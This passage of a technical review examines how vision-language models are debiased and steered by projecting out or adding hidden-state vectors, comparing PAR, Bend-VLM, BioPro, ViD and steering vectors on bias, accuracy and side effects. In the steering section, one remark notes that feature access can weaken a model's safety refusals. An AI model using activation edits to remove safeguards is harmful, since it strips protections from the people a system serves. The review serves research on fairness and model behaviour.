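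Prompting sometimes worked better than either edit. On Llama, the explanation prompt reduced gender mentions on SocialCounterfactuals from 1,641 to 694, as counted by GPT-4o, while PAR reduced them only to 1,564. But on LLaVA the same prompt raised the word-pair count from 358 to 1,351, perhaps because the answers discussed gender bias. Prompting can't be compared with the edits on FACET for Llama, because the GPT-4o figures for both prompting methods are identical to those for SocialCounterfactuals, which suggests a copying error.

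### Occupations, accuracy and sentiment

A person's occupation is often relevant to a description, so Ratzlaff and colleagues also counted how often a response contained the labelled occupation. The table shows the relative change from the unedited model.

| Model and method | SocialCounterfactuals, gender edit | SocialCounterfactuals, race edit | FACET, gender edit | FACET, race edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
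| LLaVA, PAR | −17.38% | −30.12% | −4.50% | −18.34% |
| LLaVA, PARzero | −6.23% | −0.08% | 0.00% | −3.81% |
| Llama, PAR | −15.02% | −7.84% | +38.55% | +4.20% |
| Llama, PARzero | −0.40% | +2.90% | +7.25% | −7.63% |

With PAR, LLaVA lost correct occupation mentions in every condition. PARzero usually preserved them better but suppressed the target attributes less.

The loss may come from overlap between the directions for gender and occupation, as in the example of "female" and "nurse" in the first section. Ratzlaff and colleagues found a similar overlap for race in the earlier study. When they compared LLaVA's word probabilities before and after the edit, the probabilities of "Black" and "Asian" fell most, but those of "coat", "professional" and "hair" fell almost as much.

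The results suggest that after the gender edit, LLaVA mentions a person's occupation less often unprompted but can still name it when prompted. When the later study prompted LLaVA directly for the person's occupation on FACET, the average similarity between its answer and the correct label was 0.474 before the edit and 0.477 after it. This measure compares the label with the most similar word in the answer, so it could miss some errors.

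Llama's 38.55% increase on FACET is harder to explain. The same condition had 29% more gender mentions according to GPT-4o, so the responses may have become longer or included more about the person. In a sample of 100 FACET responses from the age condition, PAR made "I" and "my" more likely and "white" and "wearing" less likely. These words have little to do with age, which suggests that the edit changes the kind of text Llama generates.

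To check accuracy, Ratzlaff and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each description matched its image. The share of "yes" answers went from 70.53% to 71.77% on SocialCounterfactuals and from 64.47% to 64.33% on DA-COCO. They tested only LLaVA with PAR's race edit, so the result doesn't cover gender, PARzero or Llama. The same four percentages appear in the earlier study, so those in the later one are probably reused.

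A yes-or-no question about accuracy is also a poor test for missing information. "A person standing in a room" accurately describes a picture of a surgeon in an operating theatre, so the score could stay stable even as the generated text lost mentions of occupation.

Finally, Ratzlaff and colleagues used VADER, a dictionary-based tool, to find responses with negative sentiment. They counted these per 1,000 responses for each race in SocialCounterfactuals and computed the variance of the counts across races. A variance of 0 would mean that responses were negative equally often for every race.

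| Method | LLaVA | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.6 | 197.9 |
| PAR | 41.6 | 169.2 |
| PARzero | 16.4 | 309.9 |

PARzero reduced the variance on LLaVA but raised it by 57% on Llama, where it also reduced most mention counts. A model can therefore mention race less often while the tone of its responses differs more between races.

The smaller changes could be due to chance. If 10,000 responses were split evenly between six races and a tenth were negative, sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 54, close to LLaVA's score before any edit. Ratzlaff and colleagues report no margin of error for these figures.

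### What fewer mentions establish

A lower count shows that the model mentions an attribute less often, which may be all that a user wants. Whether the mentions were a problem depends on the task. Three of the five prompts were requests for a story, a backstory or a self-description, where gender and age are normal details.

A model can avoid mentioning gender, race or age and still describe groups differently. For example, it could call a man "a confident professional" and a woman "an attractive person with a warm smile" without mentioning either person's gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that image tokens can also lean towards one gender while the text stays neutral. In *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) similarly report that VLMs often chose a fair answer to multiple-choice questions while their probabilities still strongly favoured one group.

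Unequal treatment requires a different test, such as changing the person's gender and checking whether the answer changes. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this test with pairs of synthetic pictures and a choice between two occupations. In one example, the probability of "legal secretary" was 93.65% for the original picture and 77.29% after the gender changed, a difference of 16.36 percentage points. Projecting a gender subspace out of the visual features only reduced this difference to 14.25 points.

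Over ten pairs of occupations, the same projection lowered the bias score from 23.24 to 22.38 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 15.70 to 15.45 on Qwen3-VL. It also had little effect on free descriptions. The gap between men and women in the use of stereotypical words rose from 9.34 to 9.68 on LLaVA-1.5 and fell from 11.68 to 11.33 on Qwen3-VL, although the gap in positive sentiment narrowed on both. Xiao and colleagues did not test PAR, which edits the language model and finds its direction differently, but they group it with this projection. The results give little reason to assume that PAR would equalise a model's judgements.

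Other edits have had uneven effects on such judgements. In *GGSS*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between men and women in the share of "nurse" answers for pictures of nurses and doctors. A method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and projects out its direction reduced the gap from 0.625 to 0.375 on one version of LLaVA-1.6, but raised it from 0.600 to 0.625 on another.

Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, showed models a man and a woman with the same occupation and asked, for example, which one was the doctor. For each occupation, they took the absolute difference between the shares of stereotypical and counter-stereotypical answers, then averaged these differences across occupations. On Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the average was 30.2%. Steering the model with a vector built from two contrasting sets of examples raised it to 37.2%. This method is closely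 related to PAR but adds the vector instead of projecting it out.

Weakening a model's recognition of an attribute could even increase bias, if the model needs that recognition to avoid a stereotype. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao et al., 2025) reports evidence for this in the text-only model Llama 3. When asked to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model linked "black" with the negative word in 64.1% of cases, and the safety-trained version did so in 91.4%. Yet safety training reduced how often the model agreed with such associations when asked about them directly, from 49.6% to 8.1%.

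The hidden states of a smaller version suggested why. After safety training, the model represented "black" and "white" in the matching task mainly as colours. When Sun, Mao and colleagues replaced these states with ones from a prompt explicitly about race, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This result depends on the ambiguity of the two words, so it may not apply to photographs of people. But it is a reason to test a model's decisions after an edit like PAR, even if the model's text no longer mentions race.

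It is also unclear whether the models still represent the attributes after the edit. The abstract of the earlier study suggests that the method can stop LLaVA from representing them internally, but the experiments measured only its output. A probe trained on the edited states could test this. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) used probes to test a different kind of steering, in which users direct an image encoder with text prompts. Prompts that pointed to the background made gender and race harder to decode, but the probes always performed above chance.

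### When the description is useful

A description without these attributes is worse for some users. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports interviews with blind users of Be My AI, an app that describes photographs. Participants appreciated hearing about people's gender, age and ethnicity. One enjoyed learning from a picture that a friend was East Asian, which a blind person doesn't always know.

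The same users also had reasons to want fewer labels. Three reported errors or problems with gender. In one case, the app mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair. In another case, it called a short-haired woman "a person", which avoided a wrong guess but left out something the user wanted to know. One participant objected to the label "an old woman" for someone with grey hair and suggested "a woman with grey hair". Written guidelines offer limited help with such choices because they lack specifics on how to describe people's appearance, according to *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021).

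Some of PARzero's outputs resemble the participant's suggestion. LLaVA had described a man at work as "a black man", probably from a developing country. The edited response described "a man with dark skin" and short black hair, which keeps the visible detail and drops the guess about his country. A less reassuring example is an elderly woman in a market, whom the original text wrongly placed in an old people's home. The age edit removed her age and the error, but the new text stated that she was a native of India, while the original had said only that she might be from a different culture or country.

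An engineer can choose when to apply the edit and how strongly. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the strength that minimized bias also made their models much less able to report the targeted attribute from close-ups of faces. At half the standard strength, Qwen3-VL's recognition of race stayed within 4 percentage points of the unedited model's, and the edit still achieved 55% of the standard-strength reduction in racial bias on questions about salary and education. The researchers recommend a moderate strength, or no edit, when a user asks for a demographic description or a clinical record needs one.

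## Removing gender only where it is irrelevant

A search for "a photo of a doctor" should not favour men, but a search for "a pregnant woman" should still return women. An edit that removes gender from every input may improve the first search but spoil the second, so later methods adapt the edit to the query or the picture. This worked well in image search, where a method called Bend-VLM gave much more balanced results than a fixed edit. Captions are harder, and although BioPro is meant to edit only the pictures that don't show a person's gender, it also removed gender words from many captions where the gender was visible.

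### One projection for every text

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, edited only CLIP's text vectors. They put the vectors of texts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" into the columns of a matrix A and projected all of them out of every query z:

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

z′ = P₀ z

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If A has a single column of length 1, the formula gives the ordinary projection. The method is called closed-form because the formula gives the matrix directly, without training.

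The projection removes what the two texts share as well as how they differ. Suppose their vectors are (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), where the first coordinate represents what they share, a photo of a person, and the second represents gender. Projecting out both vectors turns the query (2, 0.5, 1) into (0, 0, 1). Projecting out only their difference would give (2, 0, 1).

A few short texts may also capture gender poorly, so Chuang and colleagues added a calibration step. It uses pairs of texts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", which should have nearly the same vector once gender is removed. For a single pair whose vectors differ by d, the calibration multiplies the query's component along d by 1 / (1 + λ|d|²) before the projection. With |d| = 0.5 and their setting of λ = 1000, 1/251 of the component remains.

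When CLIP ViT-L/14 classified hair colour on CelebA, calibration raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 72.8% to 76.1%, while plain projection lowered it to 71.1%. The effect on gender balance in searches of FairFace depended on the model. Max Skew, which measures how far one gender dominates the results, fell from 0.206 to 0.102 on ViT-B/32 but only from 0.206 to 0.200 on ViT-L/14.

The same matrix also edits texts that state a gender. In an example from *SANER*, Stable Diffusion drew men for "a female doctor" after the projection. *SANER* instead trains a small network on neutral versions of captions, such as "A person is eating salad" for "A woman is eating salad". The network is trained to make the neutral text equally similar to the "woman" and "man" versions, while a separate penalty discourages changes to the original caption's vector. This method needs training but no gender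 labels.

### A fixed projection can increase the skew

In their 2026 comparison, An and colleagues included 25 queries built on negative stereotypes, with words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". They report a Max Skew (multiplied by 100) of 33.8 for the unedited ViT-B/16 and 52.0 after the fixed projection. In a balanced gallery, the larger gender's share of the results would have risen from about 70% to 84%. Bend-VLM lowered the skew to 9.1, a share of about 55%, from 32.5 in An and colleagues' own reproduction of the baseline.

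*BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported the same values of 33.8 and 52.0, so the 2026 comparison is not independent evidence that projection backfires. The original tests cover more cases, though. The table gives their Max Skew for gender on the stereotype queries, also multiplied by 100.

| Images and model | Unedited | Fixed projection | With calibration | Bend-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
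| FairFace, ViT-B/16 | 33.8 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 8.0 |
| FairFace, ViT-L/14 | 30.0 | 15.5 | 16.6 | 8.6 |
| UTKFace, ViT-B/16 | 30.8 | 38.4 | 44.7 | 9.7 |
| UTKFace, ViT-L/14 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 6.7 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 74.9 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 13.9 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 70.2 | 29.1 | 22.3 | 21.7 |

The fixed projection increased the skew in three cases and reduced it in three. Its effect also depended on the type of query. *SANER* reports that on FairFace with ViT-B/16, the projection reduced the skew for adjectives from 22.9 to 15.4 but raised it for occupations from 33.7 to 37.4. A projection that balances one set of searches may therefore not balance another.

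A likely reason is that the projection makes a query neutral with respect to texts, while a search compares the query with images. Suppose the text direction for gender is (1, 0), and the query for "nurse" is (0, 1) after the projection. Suppose also that pictures of male nurses average (0.8, 0.6) and pictures of female nurses average (−0.6, 0.8). The query's similarity is then 0.6 to the men and 0.8 to the women, so the search still favours women even though the query has no component along the text direction for gender.

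### How Bend-VLM adapts to each query

Bend-VLM makes two changes to the query. It first finds a gender direction for that query, because the difference between a male and a female nurse may not match the difference between a baby boy and a baby girl. A 7-billion-parameter language model rewrites "a photo of a nurse" as "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse". Bend-VLM subtracts the original query's vector from each, adds general texts such as "a picture of a man", and projects all of these directions out.

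It then balances the query against images. From a reference set with gender labels, it takes the 100 pictures of men and the 100 pictures of women that are closest to the projected query z′. If m and f are the average vectors of these two groups, it looks for the vector nearest to z′ that is equally similar to both. Gerych and colleagues present this as an optimisation problem, but with two genders the solution is another projection:

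g = m − f

z* = z′ − (z′ · g / |g|²) g

Bend-VLM then scales the result to length 1. In the nurse example, g = (1.4, −0.2). Before scaling, z* is (0.14, 0.98), and its dot product with each average is 0.70. The balancing step has put back a small component along the text direction for gender to offset the difference between the images.

A test on CelebA with hair colour queries and ViT-B/16 shows that the two steps serve different purposes. AUC here measures how well CLIP recognises hair colour for the gender on which it performs worse.

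| Steps used | Max Skew | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.701 |
| Projection only | 0.299 | 0.772 |
| Balancing only | 0.256 | 0.700 |
| Both | 0.191 | 0.772 |

The projection accounts for the gain in accuracy, and the balancing step reduces the skew further.

### What Bend-VLM needs and where it falls short

The balancing step needs pictures of people with gender labels. In the main tests, Gerych and colleagues used half of each dataset as the reference set and searched the other half, so the reference pictures were unusually well matched to the pictures being searched. When they instead used FairFace as the reference set for searches of CelebA, Max Skew rose from 0.191 to 0.220 on ViT-B/16 and fell from 0.132 to 0.116 on ViT-L/14. A different reference set can therefore work, at least when both sets show faces. The method also adds computation, since each new query requires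 running the language model and searching the reference set.

Bend-VLM did not always reduce the skew. On FLAVA, another model that matches images and text, Max Skew for hair colour queries rose from 0.164 to 0.213, although a second measure of imbalance improved. Removing gender also increased racial skew on FairFace, by 38% on one measure and 25% on another. The balancing step alone hardly changed racial skew, so the projection appears to cause the increase.

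Gerych and colleagues also tried the method on ClipCap, a model that writes captions from a single CLIP vector. They themselves picked 20 pictures with harmful captions and judged the new captions. Six were less harmful than the originals, three more harmful and eleven equally harmful.

Bend-VLM has no step for checking whether gender is relevant to a query. Gerych and colleagues assume that queries are neutral and suggest using a language model or a list of gender words to exempt those that aren't, such as "a picture of a male nurse". A word list would exempt "a pregnant woman" but miss "a patient giving birth". Bend-VLM would then make the query about giving birth equally similar to its closest pictures of men and women, which is not what the user wants.

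### BioPro and captions of ambiguous pictures

A picture has no gender words to check, so a captioning method must judge from the image whether to intervene. *BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides pictures into neutral ones, where the person's gender is unclear, and explicit ones, where it is visible. The aim is for captions to use "person" for neutral pictures and keep "man" or "woman" for explicit ones. The idea comes from research on text-only models, which distinguishes stereotypes, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman, from differences that matter, such as those in some medical descriptions.

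BioPro builds its gender directions from 5,000 male-female pairs of SocialCounterfactuals images. It subtracts one hidden state from the other in each pair and finds the directions along which these differences are largest, keeping two in the main test. For a new image, it measures the size of the hidden state's component along the leading direction. If this is below a threshold, BioPro projects out both directions; otherwise it leaves the state unchanged.

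Lin and colleagues set the threshold with labelled COCO photographs, so the method needs some labels even though it trains no network. They then measured the share of captions that contained gender words for a separate half of the photographs.

| Model and method | Gender unclear | Gender visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unedited | 36.2% | 80.3% |
| BioPro | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| BioPro without the threshold | 20.3% | 61.9% |
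| Prompt asking for neutral wording | 16.3% | 54.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, unedited | 15.9% | 72.6% |
| BioPro | 12.3% | 64.1% |
| BioPro without the threshold | 11.3% | 55.5% |

On LLaVA-1.5, the threshold kept gender words in nearly 7 percentage points more of the captions for explicit pictures. The increase for neutral pictures, where gender should be removed, was under 3 points. But BioPro still removed gender from many captions that should have kept it. The test half contained about 1,700 neutral and 5,400 explicit pictures, so these percentages imply that the edit removed gender words from about 225 neutral captions and 620 explicit ones on LLaVA-1.5. On LLaVA-NeXT, it removed them from about 60 neutral captions and 460 explicit ones.

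Lin and colleagues combine the two results into one score:

score = √(neutral share² + (change in explicit share)²)

BioPro reduced the score (lower is better) from 36.2 to 25.7 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 15.9 to 14.9 on LLaVA-NeXT. The score gives both groups of pictures equal weight, so it does not show the larger number of explicit captions that changed. It also counts any gender word, right or wrong, so an edit that changed "man" to "woman" throughout would leave the score the same.

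A more basic limitation of the threshold is that the size of the gender component shows how strongly the model associates a picture with gender, which may not match how clearly the picture shows a person's gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that colours and occupations alone could push image tokens towards one gender. If these cues produce a large component, BioPro does not remove it, so it may miss the cases where the stereotype is strongest.

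### Generated pictures cannot leave gender out

A caption can say "a person", but a generated picture of a person usually looks like a man or a woman, and removing gender from the prompt doesn't determine which one the generator will draw. Lin and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-dev with ten occupations and 100 pictures for each. On average, 93.2% of the pictures for an occupation showed the same gender, and projection reduced this only to 92.1%.

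BioPro therefore adds a push towards the rarer gender. For prompts that usually produce women, it computes a matrix P that stays close to the projection but also moves the vectors of female prompts towards those of male prompts:

minimise |P − P⊥|² + λ|P Z_f − Z_m|²

P⊥ is the ordinary projection, and Z_f and Z_m contain the vectors of the female and male prompts. A second matrix does the reverse for prompts that usually produce men. With this addition, the larger gender's share fell to 67.8% for neutral prompts. Prompts that named a gender still produced it in 99.8% of pictures.

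Chuang and colleagues had made a similar choice for Stable Diffusion, using the calibration without the projection because they wanted to balance gender rather than erase it. Across 20 occupations not used to compute the matrix, the more common gender's average share fell from about 79% to 75% according to a classifier, and from 83% to 76% according to human annotators. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) likewise tests whether pictures for "a designer" are balanced by gender and whether those for "a female designer" show no men.

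### ViD and accuracy about visible gender

ViD is meant to make a model rely more on the picture when it names a gender. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, argue that associations in the language model can outweigh visual evidence, for example when a model calls a female guard a man. ViD changes the attention weights by adding a matrix M to the scores before the softmax:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

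Q and K determine how much each position attends to the others, d is the length of the vectors in Q and K, and V contains the information that attention moves. M favours the flow of information from image tokens to text positions. An engineer sets the strength of M once for each of three groups of layers (early, middle and late) and does not change the model's weights.

It is unclear how M works. The formula only lets it block a connection or leave it unchanged, but the experiments use strengths from 0.1 to 10. Zhao and colleagues also say that ViD stops language from influencing the image tokens. LLaVA's image tokens can't attend to the question anyway, so blocking that influence would change little. The effect probably comes from how text positions divide their attention between the image and other text.

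The evaluation compares the gender in an answer with the annotated gender. On FACET, the error score for occupations fell from 0.1142 to 0.0974, a relative reduction of 14.7%. For combinations of occupation, skin tone and hair, it fell by 10.3%. The main results use a reversed score, in which 1 is best.

| Model and images | Score | Answers that name a gender |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, FACET | 0.927 → 0.993 | 100% → 95.4% |
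| LLaVA, COCO | 0.671 → 0.998 | 100% → 91.2% |
| LLaVA, FairFace | 0.966 → 0.980 | 100% → 95.4% |
| InstructBLIP, FACET | 0.890 → 0.981 | 100% → 100% |
| Shikra, FACET | 0.918 → 0.890 | 5.0% → 44.2% |
| Shikra, FairFace | 0.599 → 0.878 | 72.1% → 76.6% |

The second column matters because a model can avoid errors by not naming a gender. The scoring formula is supposed to exclude such answers, but another attention pattern scored 0.9994 with only nine gendered answers, which is impossible if only those nine count. So some results may count answers that name no gender as correct. This could explain at most 9 of the 33 points that LLaVA gained on COCO, but most of its gain on FACET and all of its gain on FairFace. InstructBLIP's gain is more convincing because InstructBLIP named a gender every time.

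ViD also made some answers less balanced. LLaVA's ratio of "male" to "female" answers on FairFace fell from 0.93 to 0.71. Zhao and colleagues recommend a strength of 1.0 in the late layers, but in their comparison a strength of 0.1 scored about as well and gave more even ratios on both FACET and COCO.

The edit had little effect on general ability. Scores on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images, fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and processing time rose by less than 1%. On POPE, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.1%, but the share of real objects it recognised fell from 82.3% to 75.8%. The edit seems to have made LLaVA more likely to answer "no".

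### Three goals that conflict

These methods use different definitions of a fair output. Bend-VLM aims for equal treatment of men and women in search results, and BioPro has a similar aim for generated pictures. ViD aims for accuracy about the gender that annotators saw. BioPro's captions should mention gender when it is visible and omit it otherwise, while PAR, from the previous section, suppresses mentions of gender for every picture.

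Papers also define equal representation differently. Chuang and colleagues compare search results with an even split, whereas Gerych and colleagues compare them with the gallery's gender mix. If 40% of the people in a gallery are men, a search that ignores gender should return about 40% men, which would count as skewed under the even-split standard. Bend-VLM's balancing step makes male and female nurses equally similar to the query on average, which doesn't exactly match either standard. If the gallery has ten times as many female nurses as male nurses, most of the results will still show women.

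For a picture of a nurse seen from behind, silence about gender means writing "a nurse". Equal representation would mean writing "a man" for half of such pictures and "a woman" for the other half, which would add guesses that the pictures don't support. Accuracy about visible gender doesn't apply, because none is visible. If the nurse turns around and is visibly a woman, "a woman" is the accurate description, but an edit that always enforces silence would remove "woman". When a user asks a generator for a picture of a nurse, silence is rarely possible and there is no real person to describe accurately, so equal representation across many pictures is the most relevant goal.

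One edit can't satisfy all of these because the same gender component may need to be removed from one picture and kept in another. Suppose two pictures both have a "female" component of 2, one because it shows a woman's face and the other because the model associates scrubs with women. Removing the component loses correct information about the woman whose face is visible, while keeping it allows a guess about the person in scrubs. No threshold on this component can separate the two pictures. Other parts of the hidden state may show whether a face is visible, and a classifier trained on COCO's "unsure" labels could detect this, but the method would then require training.

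The scores also differ in which answers they count as good. If a model correctly describes a visible woman as "a person", the answer is left out of ViD's formula, counts against the model in BioPro's score, and is a success under a count of gender mentions. A comparison between these methods therefore needs to specify the task and report results separately for inputs that state or show a gender and inputs that don't.

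## Steering answers and captions with added vectors, and what else changes

Most of the edits so far subtract something from a model's features. Adding a vector can instead push the output towards a chosen target, such as the answer "no" or a caption that mentions colours. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA-1.5 and two other VLMs in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*. Their vectors usually produced more of the target output, but also changed details and answers that should have stayed the same. In the worst case, a vector meant to turn "yes" into "no" cut accuracy from 74.7% to 40.8% on questions that didn't ask for a yes, a no or a number.

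### From hidden states to shift vectors

Khayatan and colleagues take images whose captions contain a chosen word, such as "person", and record one hidden state per image at that word. They group the states with K-means, which assigns each state to the nearest of K group averages, recomputes the averages and repeats. Each final average is a concept vector. To see what a concept represents, they look at the images that match it best and read the vector with the logit lens. For one "person" concept, the logit lens gave the words "body", "ocean", "wave" and "surf".

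They first used these concepts to study fine-tuning. They ran the same images through a model before and after fine-tuning, and computed a concept shift vector for each group of images:

Δ = average of (state in the fine-tuned model − state in the original model)

Adding Δ to the original concept should give something close to the fine-tuned one. For models fine-tuned on captions about places, colours or sentiments, most shifted concepts shared more of their top words with the fine-tuned concepts than the unshifted ones did. The method worked better when the individual images in a group had moved in similar directions. This consistency correlated with the quality of the result at 0.65 for colours, 0.58 for places and 0.45 for sentiments. A single vector summarises a group of states well only when they change together, and this limitation also applies to steering.

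For steering, Khayatan and colleagues take differences within one model. A coarse vector compares two sets of outputs, and a fine-grained vector connects two concepts:

s_coarse = average state for target outputs − average state for other outputs

s_fine = target concept − original concept

The method adds the chosen vector s, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden states at one layer, at all token positions. If states for "yes" average (4, 1) and states for "no" average (1, 3), the vector from "yes" to "no" is (−3, 2). With α = 1, adding it turns the state (5, 1) into (2, 3). Khayatan and colleagues found that 50 examples were enough for a clear effect, and that using more than about 500 made little further difference.

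### A boy in pajamas

In one experiment, Khayatan and colleagues steered LLaVA toward neutral words instead of gendered ones in captions of COCO photographs. They collected 420 photographs where both the human caption and the model's caption used a gendered word, and 198 where both used a neutral word such as "person" or "child". They split each set into five concepts, matched every gendered concept with the most similar neutral one, and subtracted the gendered concept from the neutral one.

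LLaVA described one photograph as "a boy in pajamas is playing a video game on a television". Adding the coarse vector, which runs from the average gendered state to the average neutral state, did not change this caption. The fine-grained method selects a vector according to the word that LLaVA is about to write, and it changed the caption to "a child is playing a video game on a nintendo wii". This edit replaced "boy" as intended, but it also removed the pajamas and replaced the television with a Nintendo Wii.

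Two other published examples show similar changes. In one caption, a man in a red jacket became a skier with some trees behind him and no jacket mentioned. In the other, a woman in a white and blue shirt became a tennis player with no shirt mentioned. All three captions lost the clothing, perhaps because the gendered concepts also represent clothes. In a cleaner edit, "a young boy with curly hair" became "a child with curly hair", and the rest of the caption stayed the same.

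The table shows how many gendered terms became neutral.

| Model | Gendered terms | Coarse vector | Fine-grained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 794 | 29% | 80% |
| Idefics2 | 815 | 29% | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | 926 | 14% | 32% |

Khayatan and colleagues call this debiasing, but the people who captioned these photographs had also named a gender, so the edit often removes visible information instead of a guess. They also report no accuracy score for the edited captions, so their results don't show how common changes like the lost pajamas are.

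### Answers that should have stayed the same

Off-target changes are easier to measure in question answering. Khayatan and colleagues built vectors to steer answers from "yes" to "no", from "1" to "3" and from "white" to "black", and applied each to about 5,000 questions from the VQAv2 benchmark. The table gives percent accuracy on yes-or-no questions, number questions and all others.

| Model | Vector | Yes/no | Number | Other |
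|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 90.8 | 58.5 | 71.1 |
| | Yes → no | 69.0 | 56.8 | 69.0 |
| | 1 → 3 | 90.7 | 54.5 | 71.1 |
| | White → black | 90.4 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | None | 95.2 | 77.3 | 74.7 |
| | Yes → no | 65.0 | 58.4 | 40.8 |
| | 1 → 3 | 95.3 | 41.7 | 74.2 |
| | White → black | 95.3 | 76.4 | 68.3 |
| Idefics2 | None | 93.8 | 62.6 | 73.8 |
| | Yes → no | 65.0 | 61.5 | 62.2 |
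| | 1 → 3 | 94.1 | 39.2 | 72.9 |
| | White → black | 93.8 | 62.8 | 64.3 |

Accuracy must fall on the questions a vector targets, because a model that answers "no" whatever the picture shows will often be wrong. On LLaVA, the yes-to-no vector changed 828 answers and lowered accuracy on the other two types of question by only about 2 points. Qwen2-VL lost 19 points on number questions and 34 on the rest, which contradicts Khayatan and colleagues' statement that accuracy on other types changes slightly. Its yes-or-no answers rose from 1,861 to 3,034, so it must have answered "yes" or "no" to over a thousand questions that asked for something else.

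The white-to-black vector was imprecise even on LLaVA. It removed 98 "white" answers but added 441 "black" ones, so most of the new "black" answers replaced something other than "white". The position of the edit probably explains this. Khayatan and colleagues steer LLaVA's answers at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix W remain:

W(h + αs) = Wh + αWs

Leaving aside the normalisation, the vector changes a given word's score by the same amount for every picture. The score for "black", for example, rises equally whether the object is white, red or green. The edit may therefore be little more than a fixed adjustment to the scores of a few words, and comparing the two would be useful.

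Counting target outputs can also overstate success, because nonsensical answers are counted too. Adding a vector towards numerical answers raised their number from 122 to 201, but when asked how a man was wearing his cap, the model changed its answer from "backwards" to "2012".

Steering also changed captions. Adding a colour vector increased the number of captions that mentioned a colour from 1,309 to 2,561, and adding a sentiment vector increased the number that mentioned a sentiment from 2 to 48. But the sentiment vector also turned a caption about a baby elephant held by two adults into one about two baby elephants playfully fighting, so at least one of those two captions must be wrong.

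In a safety test with 100 harmful requests, steering reduced the number that Qwen2-VL failed to refuse from 45 to 5. The steered model still answered 97 of 100 questions about how to prevent harm, so the vector did not make it refuse everything. Someone with access to a model's features can remove a bias, but can also insert one or weaken a safeguard.

### Too much strength, and fluent errors

When Khayatan and colleagues raised α above 1, the captions' CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human captions, fell sharply, and some outputs only repeated one or two words. LLaVA's output also degraded when Marin-Llobet and colleagues added too much of the female direction, and PROJECTAWAY produced nonsense when it subtracted too much.

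Steering has no standard safe strength, partly because hidden states differ in length between models. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tried strengths of 10 to 60 for unit vectors on PaliGemma2, but only 0.2 to 1.2 on Idefics3, whose states are much shorter.

At strengths too low to break down the text, an added vector can still make the model describe an image fluently but wrongly. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) took 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes, such as chicken and pizza, and subtracted the average image-token state for one class from that for the other. They added the resulting vectors to every image token in LLaVA-NeXT. In one example, the model first described a live chicken on ground covered with leaves. At a moderate strength it described a roasted chicken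 on a bed of dried leaves or herbs, and at a higher strength a pizza on a wooden table. In another example, the description changed from two lions to two people in lion costumes, and then to two people with backpacks.

Rajaram and colleagues scored the text for coherence and for how far it had moved towards the target, and both scores agreed well with human judgements. Neither score takes the picture into account, so a perfect description of a pizza would get full marks on both even if the picture showed no pizza. The scores suit the researchers' purpose of showing that the vectors affect the output, but an engineer who wants better captions also has to compare the text with the picture.

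### Random vectors and prompts as baselines

When adding a vector improves accuracy, the gain could come from the vector's particular direction or from almost any disturbance. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) tests this well by adding reasoning vectors taken from text-only language models to VLMs, then repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length at the same layers. The table shows average accuracy over six tests.

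| Model | Unedited | Random vector | Reasoning vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.6% | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 67.8% | 66.1% | 69.0% |

The gains are small, but random vectors did not reproduce them.

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared steered models with unedited ones on pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs. The correct answer depended on whether the model was supposed to rely on the picture or on common knowledge. Setting the component along one learned direction gave better control over this choice than the unedited models had, even without an instruction in the prompt. The method requires training, because Li and colleagues had to fit the direction, and they located it in fine-tuned copies of the models before using it in the originals.

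Prompting is a more practical baseline, since it needs no access to hidden states. Gan and colleagues compared it with adding vectors taken from the text-only language models that three VLMs were built on. They used one benchmark, CV-Bench, to tune the vectors' layer and strength and to choose the best of 30 prompts. On five other datasets on counting and object positions, the best kind of vector raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, while the prompt raised it by 1.0.

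Much of that difference comes from CLEVR, a dataset of simple shapes, where the average gain was 19.6 points, compared with about 4.5 across the other four datasets. Idefics3 went from 59.8% to 94.0% on CLEVR, and vectors from two other methods also raised its score by more than 24 points. A jump this large could come partly from a change in how the model formats its answers, so it would help to know whether a random vector has the same effect. Gan and colleagues don't report this test.

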